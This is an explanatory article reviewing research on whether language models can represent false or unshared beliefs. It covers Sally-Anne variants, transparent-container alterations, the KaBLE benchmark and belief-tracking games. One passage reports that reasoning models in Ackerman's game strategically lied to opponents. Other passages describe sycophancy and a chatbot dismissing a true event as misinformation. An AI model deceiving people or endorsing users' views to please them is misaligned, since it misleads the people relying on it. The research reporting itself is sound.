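# Theory of mind in AI systems: representing beliefs that differ from the majority's or from the AI's own

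## What does it mean to represent a belief one does not share?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use these to predict their actions. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. Developmental psychologists later studied the ability in children. In the 2020s researchers began to ask whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have it too.

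Much of the difficulty comes from beliefs that the observer does not share. If everyone believed the same true things, an observer could predict what people would do from the facts and what they want, without considering their beliefs. But a chatbot's users include people who are mistaken, people with unusual opinions, and people who are right about something the chatbot gets wrong.

### Beliefs and values

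Actions follow from a person's beliefs (what they take to be true) and values (what they want or care about) together. Suppose a parent refuses a vaccine for a child they love because they believe it is more likely to harm the child than to protect it. If they came to believe the opposite, they would accept the vaccine out of the same love. If they still believed the vaccine was harmful but wanted to hurt the child, they would insist on it. An observer therefore cannot tell from the refusal alone what the parent cares about, and has to weigh how likely each explanation is.

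Such parents are fairly common. KFF (2025), a US health-policy research organisation, and The Washington Post polled more than 2,700 parents and found that 16% had at some time skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. Most of these parents gave side effects and safety as their top reasons; 67% called worry about side effects a major reason, according to The Hill's *1 in 6 parents reject vaccine recommendations*. These reasons are self-reported and won't explain every case. The rate of skipping or delaying vaccines was 36% among White parents who described themselves as very religious and 46% among parents who homeschool. Different values, different beliefs about medicine, or both may contribute to the rates in these groups.

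Premack and Woodruff distinguished wants from beliefs. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a man struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. They preferred the explanation that Sarah attributed to the man both a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it. But they also described a more limited possibility, in which the animal understands the man's purpose and then picks what it would do in his place. They called this "a theory of mind restricted to purpose".

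An observer with only that more limited ability would badly misunderstand why the parent refuses the vaccine. It would take for granted its own view of the facts, including that the vaccine is safe, so it could explain the refusal only by supposing that something is wrong with what the parent wants.

### The Sally-Anne test

Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explained why Sarah's choices could not show that she attributed beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates the argument with an example. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A may expect B to look in the basket merely because the chocolate is there. Predicting from the facts and predicting from B's belief give different answers only when that belief is false. Here it is true, so a correct answer is no evidence that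 A considered B's mind.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this idea in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. In the simplified version, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The child knows the chocolate is in the box, but the right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. A child who gives the chocolate's real location fails the test.

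According to the abstract of Wimmer and Perner's study, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, the share of children who answered correctly in both of the stories they saw rose from 0% at ages 3–4 to 57% at ages 4–6 and 86% at ages 6–9. The 4–6-year-olds who answered incorrectly had usually remembered where the object started out, so forgetting explains little of this pattern.

A less famous part of the same experiment combined belief with intention. The character who had missed the move now wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Because he believed the object was still in its old place, he would send a friend there, where the friend would find nothing, and a rival to the other place, where the object actually was. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would mistake the helpful act for the hostile one. Among children who had got his belief right, 85% of the answers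 about what he would do were also right.

Bloom and German consider passing the test informative, but they argue that a child can fail for reasons unrelated to minds, since the task also demands memory, attention and careful interpretation of the question. Three-year-olds fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no belief. Yet even two-year-olds act on what others know. When they wanted a toy from a high shelf, they named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been absent when it was put there.

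Passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence that a machine can represent another's belief than that a person can. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the problem with the mirror test, in which an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not be evidence that it recognised itself. Similarly, a program that always named the first hiding place would pass every Sally-Anne story in which Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is away. A true-belief story can serve as a control. If Sally watches Anne move the chocolate to the box, the right answer is the box, and the program fails.

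### What a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that its basic training is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous quantities of text. People with all sorts of beliefs wrote that text, so to predict it well, a model has to continue a sentence from an anti-vaccine forum differently from a sentence in a paediatrics textbook. It also has to continue stories. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the plot of Little Red Riding Hood depends on a false belief, and suggest that fiction works as a large training set for theory of mind.

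Developers then train the model to act as an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good replies, and by adjusting it towards the replies that human raters prefer. After this, the system answers mostly from a single point of view, and it becomes reasonable to speak of the AI's own view, meaning what it asserts when someone asks a question without hinting at an answer. That view is based on training data that stop at a knowledge cutoff, and information about later events reaches the model only through the conversation or tools such as web search.

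### False, unusual, or at odds with the AI

A belief can differ from the facts, from the majority view, or from the AI's own view. Beliefs that differ from one of these but match another are more common than one might expect.

A false belief is one that does not match the facts, no matter who holds it or how many people share it. In the KFF survey, 9% of parents held the false belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine can cause autism. The equally unsupported belief that children are healthier when their vaccines are spaced out was more common, held by 41% of parents and half of Republican parents. A belief is non-mainstream if only a minority of the relevant population holds it, so the same belief can be non-mainstream in one population but not in another.

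Minority beliefs can also be true. KFF asked parents about four claims that scientists and public health officials reject, among them that the measles vaccine causes measles. Depending on the claim, only a quarter to a half of parents said it was false, while between four in ten and two-thirds said they did not know enough to say. So on at least one claim, parents who answered correctly were a clear minority, though the others were more often unsure than convinced the claim was true. The few people in 1600 who correctly thought the Earth went round the Sun are a starker example.

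Recent news provides examples of true beliefs that an AI does not share. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts that when the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply was "That didn't happen". The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search more than they blame stale data. Another chatbot, Perplexity, also denied the event and explained the user's true belief as the product of deception, saying that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

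In the Sally-Anne story, Sally's belief that the chocolate is in the basket differs from the facts, from what everyone else believes, and from what the test-taker believes. A system could therefore pass the test without distinguishing false beliefs from unusual ones or from ones it does not share. That confusion would do harm in the Maduro case.

### Attributing a belief without endorsing it

"This parent believes the vaccine is dangerous" is a belief attribution, and it can be true even if the vaccine is safe. Someone who says "The vaccine is dangerous" endorses the belief, meaning they treat it as true. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket attributes a belief to Sally without endorsing it.

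Wimmer and Perner described their task as a test of representing a belief as wrong in relation to one's own knowledge. This suits a story in which the test-taker has seen everything, but it is too demanding as a general requirement because the observer's own knowledge may be wrong. An observer can attribute a belief to someone without judging whether it is true. For example, a chatbot with an old knowledge cutoff can correctly register that a user believes Maduro has been captured, and work out what the user will want to ask next, before anyone has settled whether the capture took place.

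The distinction affects what an assistant says to the vaccine-refusing parent. The assistant can recognise that the parent is refusing out of fear and still state that the evidence shows the vaccine is safe. Understanding the parent does not require agreeing that the vaccine is dangerous. A model that agreed because the parent thought so would show sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view because the user holds it.

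### Answering, acting, and what happens inside

Saying that a system "represents" someone's belief may mean that it answers questions about the belief correctly, that it takes the belief into account without being asked about it, or that it has an internal state for the belief, separate from its state for the facts. An assistant might explain that a parent refused a treatment because they think it is dangerous, yet ignore that fear when the same parent asks for help planning a clinic visit.

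Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. They measure the two differently. Literal error is a distance between what the other agent did and what the model predicted, and the comparison can be over actions or over a more abstract feature such as the agent's beliefs. Functional error is regret, the reward a player could have earned with the best response to this particular partner minus the reward it did earn, added up over all T rounds:

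Δ = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

One demonstration used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played the same move for 100 rounds, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time. If it had played the counter to each prediction, it would have scored about 0.12 points a round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.86 less, close to the 1.0 gap for random play. The models tested are old now, and an opponent that always plays the same move hardly has beliefs to track. Still, the example shows that a system can make a correct prediction that doesn't affect what it does. *DialToM* (2026), a more recent benchmark built on dialogues, also tests separately whether a model can infer a speaker's state and whether it can use that state to forecast where the conversation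 will go.

Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's behaviour from matching the computation behind it. A lookup table, for example, can give the right products without multiplying anything. To find out whether a language model matches the computation as well as the behaviour, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which successive layers of the network update. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bat" no longer represent the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

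A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that could use the middle layers of a small model to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that, for a false-belief story, researchers would test whether probes can recover where a character thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. They caution that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and that information a probe can find may play no part in the model's output. To check for the second problem, researchers can change the activations that encode the character's belief and see whether the model's answer changes.

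Riemer and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, and think an explicit model of the other mind is optional. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that a creature could track others' false beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for an internal state to count as one of the model's own beliefs (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use), but it grants that many philosophical accounts of belief need no internal representation. The reasons for examining a system's internal states anyway are mostly practical. Behavioural tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and a system that tracks what a person believes should handle unfamiliar situations better than one that has learned what the answers to such tests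 usually look like.

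## Can language models tell what a character in a story falsely believes?

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to several language models. Some followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and others involved a container with a misleading label. He concluded that the best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children.

Kosinski argued from this result that either language models now have theory of mind or psychologists need to re-examine the false-belief tests they have used on children for decades. He took the first view. Critics suspected that the models had only learned what the answers to such stories usually look like, and much of the research since then has tried to determine which explanation is right.

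### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories that anyone thinking about the character's mind would notice. Here is one original story beside its altered version.

| | Kosinski's original | Ullman's alteration |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Full of popcorn, with a label that reads "chocolate" | The same |
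| What Sam can see | Only the outside of the bag | The popcorn, because the bag is clear plastic |
| What Sam does | Finds the bag for the first time and reads the label | The same |
| Right answer: Sam believes the bag holds | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5's probability for "popcorn" | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to each word as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of". It answered the original story correctly, but gave the same answer in the version where Sam could see the popcorn.

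GPT-3.5 also favoured "chocolate" when Sam could not read (98%), when she believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Perhaps the clearest failure came in a story where John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and then both men come back. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself.

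In each case the model gave the answer that would be right in the standard version of the story, so its success on the originals is weak evidence that it had worked out what Sam or John believed. Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply.

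Even an extra space could change the model's answer. When the altered story ended with "She loves eating" instead, GPT-3.5 correctly preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported the opposite result, an error he traced to a double space in his original prompt.

### What GPT-4 failed to infer

Natalie Shapira and colleagues later repeated the transparent-container test on a larger set of stories. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, chose the correct answer from two options only 18.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It usually chose the answer that matched the label.

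Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find which inference GPT-4 was failing to make. They took fourteen such stories, added a few words to spell out one inference at a time, and ran each version twenty times.

| Words added to the transparent-container story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
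| The character looks at the container | 40% |
| The character looks at it and recognises what it says | 27% |
| The character looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| The character looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that the character recognised the contents helped most, and the versions with similar wording show that this was not just an effect of a longer story or of any mention of a mental state. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that this happens because a model trained only on text has no visual experience of transparent bags.

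This suggests that the failure was more a gap in common sense than an inability to reason about minds. But the successful version nearly states the character's belief, so it shows that GPT-4 could use that information despite a contrary label, not how well it could infer the belief without that help. A lack of visual experience also can't explain why GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would be wrong about a cat he had just moved.

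Models also do better on false-belief questions when they first write down what a character does *not* know. When Jeon and Lee (2026) prompted four older models to do this in *PICTURE*, the models scored 7.3% higher on average than with other prompting methods.

### From human-level scores to 9%

Research results in 2024 seemed mixed. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in an expanded study by Kosinski. The study used forty custom tasks, each with true-belief controls. That year, James Strachan and colleagues also compared models with people on five kinds of test, including false belief and misdirection, and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on much of the battery.

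Melanie Sclar and colleagues then wrote a program to search for story structures that were difficult for models. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, was as low as 9% on some of the resulting stories.

These results are compatible. Strachan's team used tests that psychologists had designed for people, many of them widely discussed in the text that models learn from. Sclar's team deliberately looked for failures, so the 9% measures how badly a model can do, not how it does on a typical story. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could handle many false-belief stories but had no method that worked on all of them.

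### Reasoning models and altered stories

Since then developers have trained reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude on these stories, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

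The reasoning models did far better than GPT-3.5 had. Three of the four got full marks on both questions about a see-through shoe box with a misleading label, and Grok got half marks on one. Claude without reasoning got only half marks on each. In another story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it switched to the right answer.

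Every model still failed on two kinds of alteration, though GPT-5 earned partial credit on one of them. In the harder one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves the room, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. According to de Haan and colleagues, Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he returns. All the models answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude described the story as "a classic false belief task" in the summary of its reasoning. The researchers think the models failed because the answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

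However, the failure may be partly due to the item's wording. The story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and unlike Ullman's version, it never says that he looks around the room. A careful reader could think the question is about where Adu will go first. Because each alteration has only one story, a single ambiguous item has a large effect on the results.

There is better evidence that reasoning models attribute false beliefs too readily. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) based on reworded moved-object stories. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, in which the character knew where the object was. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the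 true-belief ones. A test with only false-belief questions would therefore have missed o1-preview's errors.

Broader benchmarks show that the classic stories no longer separate the best models. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task, and tested 22 models on them. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On the task types used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy per question clustered between 90% and 100%.

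Questions about what another person can perceive were much harder, with a median accuracy of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the models' difficulty with transparent bags. But Tong and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of an answer, which may have lowered their scores. They also tested GPT-5.1 on questions it had helped write, though human experts checked the questions.

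### The word "thinks"

Companies rarely disclose what text they used to train their leading models, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has already seen a test. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, allow more careful experiments. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on twelve moved-object stories, each in sixteen versions.

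The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which location the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. This prevents a model from succeeding by always picking, say, the most recently mentioned place. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

log odds = log P(first location) − log P(new location)

A model that takes account of what the character knows should have higher log odds when the character did not see the move. Fourteen of the 41 models reliably showed this pattern. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model did so 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which may well have done better.

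They also varied the final sentence. In some versions it said that John "thinks" the book is in a certain place, and in others that he goes there to look for it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same stories to examine this difference in 17 open-weight models. They paid special attention to OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, because they could search that data and confirm that it did not contain the test stories. These are the scores for two sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of basic training:

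| Model and story | Correct with an action verb | Correct with "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, character missed the move | 54% | 94% |
| 13 billion parameters, character saw the move | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion parameters, character missed the move | 83% | 98% |
| 32 billion parameters, character saw the move | 75% | 35% |

The word "thinks" made both models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character who had watched the object move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions weakened this effect, while training them to reason strengthened it. They also shifted one model's answers by adding or subtracting an internal signal associated with "thinks".

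They attribute this to ordinary usage. People who know that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". If they say "Alex thinks" instead, they hint that Alex may be wrong. A model that learns from such text can come to associate "thinks" with error. Trott and colleagues found that the word affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but people were influenced much more by whether the character had seen the move.

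Many of the models were sensitive to what the character knew in stories they had not seen before, which simple memorisation can't explain. But the choice of verb could overwhelm that sensitivity, so they did not track beliefs reliably. If the verb's effect carries over to conversation, a model that reads "my neighbour thinks the president has been captured" will tend to treat the neighbour as mistaken, whatever the evidence.

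### Correct answers and incomplete beliefs

Most benchmarks check one answer per question, and a model can get that answer right while getting the rest of the story wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he has no reason to believe that.

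Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore asked models to list everything that each character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. They used 895 short stories from an earlier benchmark and compared each model's list with a reference list. If P is the share of the model's entries that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference entries that the model found, then the score is

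F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

so a model does well only if it leaves little out and makes little up.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6% on this measure, though it answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Models were better at listing what had happened than at saying who knew about it. In some cases, a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened while they were away. Conversely, Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, ranked second of nine at listing beliefs but last at answering questions.

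The exact scores are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 decided which entries matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with another judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. The individual cases in which a model gave a right answer alongside wrong beliefs depend less on which models wrote the lists and judged the matches.

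Beliefs also change over time. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, wrote conversations in which someone learns something new. For example, a customer assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then finds out that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The six models they tested, mostly small or old, were better at saying what the person believed now than what he had believed earlier, though the earlier belief often explains why someone acted as they did.

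### Does a model act on what it can report?

Riemer and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that benchmarks of this kind measure only literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do), whereas people who work with an AI system depend on its functional theory of mind (acting well on those predictions). A model could score high on a story benchmark and still have the gap they found in Llama 2, which predicted its rock-paper-scissors opponent well but played hardly better than at random.

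Ackerman tested this directly with a text-based game. The model belongs to a team of two and reads a description of players who put objects into containers, move them, and enter or leave the room. The game then specifies which player must name the contents of a container. Before that player answers, the model may tell or ask a player something, or pass. A correct answer earns the player's team one point, and telling or asking deducts half a point.

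Suppose the teammate, B, has to say what is in the box. Telling B the truth earns the team half a point overall, whether or not B already knows the answer. Passing earns a full point if B knows, but nothing if somebody swapped the contents while B was out. The right move depends on what B believes, though nobody asks the model to describe that belief.

Ackerman tested 28 models, the newest from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, on 26 scenarios, ten times each. When models had to act immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the game's tasks, while some newer ones matched the human participants at acting on what *other* players knew. When models could reason first, the best came close to a perfect score. The human comparison is only a rough guide because the participants were ten people recruited through online groups about AI alignment.

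In a follow-up, several of the more capable models could report B's false belief and could act on a belief that was written down for them, but they often failed to work out the belief and act on it in one step. When asked outright, without time to reason, they identified the content of B's false belief 99.7% of the time. When they had to act at once in scenarios where the right choice depended on whether B's belief was true or false, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time. A typical mistake was to tell B something B already knew. Their accuracy rose to 97.4% when the game replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed.

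This supports Riemer and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks, because models that answered a Sally-Anne question almost perfectly did not always act sensibly in the same scenario. It also suggests the best reply to any stronger claim that language models lack functional theory of mind, which is that reasoning lets a model write the missing list, and the strongest models then act correctly almost every time. Ackerman notes that the written steps might only be triggering memorised responses. However, performance fell when players' beliefs changed more often. For models that answered immediately, it did not consistently fall when the story merely contained more events. Both results are what one would expect if the models were tracking beliefs.

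Economic games provide further evidence for this reply. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents, each of which reasoned about the other player's thinking in more depth than the last. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human participants.

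In another game, Sohail and colleagues asked older models to predict the opponent's choice first, then use that prediction to choose their own move. Every model did better this way, and GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8. Accurate prediction cannot explain all of the gains, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved even though its predictions were worse than chance. The gains therefore don't show that the models already understood their opponents and only needed help acting on that understanding.

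A model that can tell what others falsely believe can use that ability to deceive as well as to help. In Ackerman's game, models that could reason were much better at deceiving opponents, lying when an opponent knew the truth and keeping quiet when the opponent was already wrong. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. None of the studies described here tested models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better on all of these tasks.

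### From moved objects to medicine, politics and religion

A model that passes moved-object tests, including the true-belief controls, can distinguish the facts of a story from what a character believes about them. An assistant needs this ability to understand a parent who refuses a vaccine out of love for their child, but the tests are easier than that situation in several ways.

Sally's chocolate can be in only two places, so a model that can tell her belief is false can also tell what she believes. But knowing that a parent is wrong about a vaccine's safety doesn't identify the parent's belief. The parent may think that the vaccine causes autism, or that the manufacturer is hiding its side effects, and a reply that helps with the first worry may not help with the second. A person's beliefs about medicine are also tied to beliefs about doctors, governments and other people's motives. Bawatneh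 and colleagues' results suggest that models can miss these related beliefs even when they get the central one right.

The reader also learns from the story that Sally is wrong because she was out of the room. People seldom acquire a religion or a political opinion this way, and instead rely on parents, friends and sources they trust. The closest test items are those in which a friend tells a character about the popcorn or the cat. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested did well on their versions of these items, which is encouraging, but each character had a single, truthful source that nobody contradicted.

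A language model's view about vaccines, formed by a great deal of text and by its developers' training, might interfere with how it represents a parent's differing belief about them. Stories about moved objects can't test for this, because the model has no prior opinion about where Sally's chocolate is. They also don't test how a model handles a belief held by the user, which benchmarks such as KaBLE examine.

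Perhaps the most important difference is that in a false-belief story, the writer decides who is right. A model can then find the character's belief by contrasting it with the facts of the story, and the results with "thinks" suggest that some models do roughly this. The method does not work for religious questions on which there are no agreed facts, and it gives the wrong result when the other person has information the model lacks.

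One of Ackerman's tasks resembles this last situation. The model has left the room while other players remain inside, so the contents of a container may have changed without its knowledge, and it should ask its teammate before answering. No model that had to act immediately did notably better than chance. Several of them were right only 61.5% of the time even when they just had to say whether they knew the contents. Some models succeeded when they could reason first. A chatbot with an old knowledge cutoff is in a similar position to the player who has left the room. If it does not consider what it may have missed, it will mistake a well-informed user for someone with a false belief.

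## Do models recognise a false belief when the user holds it?

The stories about Sally, Sam and John are third-person tests, in which a character holds the false belief. An assistant usually encounters a false belief when a user states one while asking for help. First-person tests imitate this by attributing the false belief to the user.

When a user holds a false belief, a model can err by failing to acknowledge that the user holds it, or by endorsing it because the user does. Researchers have mostly studied these errors separately, and at least one press summary has confused them.

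### The KaBLE benchmark

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University used a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) to study models' failures to acknowledge a belief. They published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, the researchers started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half were true, and the researchers checked these against sources such as Britannica and NASA. They made the other half false by altering details. They put every sentence into thirteen question templates and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 24 models.

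A year earlier, the preprint *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) had reported results for fifteen models. The project's leaderboard page lists the templates, which fall into four groups. In the table, p stands for the sentence.

| What the question is about | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether p is true | "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" | 4 |
| Whether the user believes p | "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" | 2 |
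| Whether someone else believes p | "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?" | 4 |
| What people know about each other's knowledge | "James knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p?" | 3 |

In one example, the user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks whether they believe it. The model can choose yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true, because the user has just stated it.

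GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The press release for the paper, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives averages for how much less likely models were to acknowledge a false belief than a true one:

| Models | When the user held the belief | When James or Mary held it |
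|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models almost stopped making this error about other people but improved little when the user held the false belief. They acknowledged 95% of third-person false beliefs and 62.6% of first-person ones. The leaderboard shows different averages, 80.7% and 54.4%, which come from the preprint.

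When asked only whether a sentence was true, newer models classified 91.5% of the false ones correctly, so mistaking false sentences for true ones does not explain their failures. They seem to have trouble with users' false beliefs partly because they recognise that the beliefs are false.

### What the models failed to do

According to the publisher's release on the study, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the false belief. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* prints that release directly below a contradictory summary, in which all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". A reader of the summary would conclude that chatbots let users' mistakes pass.

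A developer who believed the summary would train models to contradict users more often, which could make the actual failure worse. KaBLE's belief questions do not penalise a model for correcting the user. A model could get full marks by answering that the user does believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and adding that the belief is false.

### Did the models misunderstand the user or the question?

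Zou takes the results as a sign that models lack a good picture of the person they are talking to. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, he describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth, rather than answering "10%".

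A less worrying explanation is that the models took the question as a request to check the answer. People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a listener may look for a more sensible question. "I think the answer is 3" is usually a cautious way of saying that the answer is 3, so if the speaker adds "Do I think that?", a helpful listener might check whether the answer is 3. A "no" would then be a correction that the multiple-choice format had turned into a false statement about the user. A sentence about what Mary believes is more naturally read as a report about Mary, which would explain why models did better with her.

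The format cannot be the whole explanation. The models answered questions about Mary in the same format, with the same false sentences. The prompt also let them write freely as long as they ended with a letter, so a model could have pointed out the error first and still chosen "yes".

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested whether models were answering the wrong question. They replaced "believe" in KaBLE's first-person template with each of seventeen other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". They ran the original and the new versions on ten open-weight models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026.

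With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the sentence was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". The five largest models handled false beliefs well when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident. This failure matters because an assistant most needs to know about a false belief when the user holds it firmly.

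The gap reversed with "seriously doubt". Models agreed more often that the user doubted a sentence when it was false than when it was true. We would expect this if they were answering whether the user was *right* to doubt it.

The models' written reasoning supports this. Nguyen and Salim used another model to classify 9,000 answers and found that the models fact-checked the sentence in 43% of them. When the sentence was false, the models answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they fact-checked it and 75.8% of the time if they didn't. For instance, Gemma 3 received the claim that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to take the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true", listed the historical errors, and answered that the user did not suppose it.

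That comparison alone doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, because some sentences might invite both. So the researchers added a line to the prompt reminding the model that its job was not fact-checking but answering the question about the user's stated belief. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false sentences rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. These are the results for "believe" in six of the ten models:

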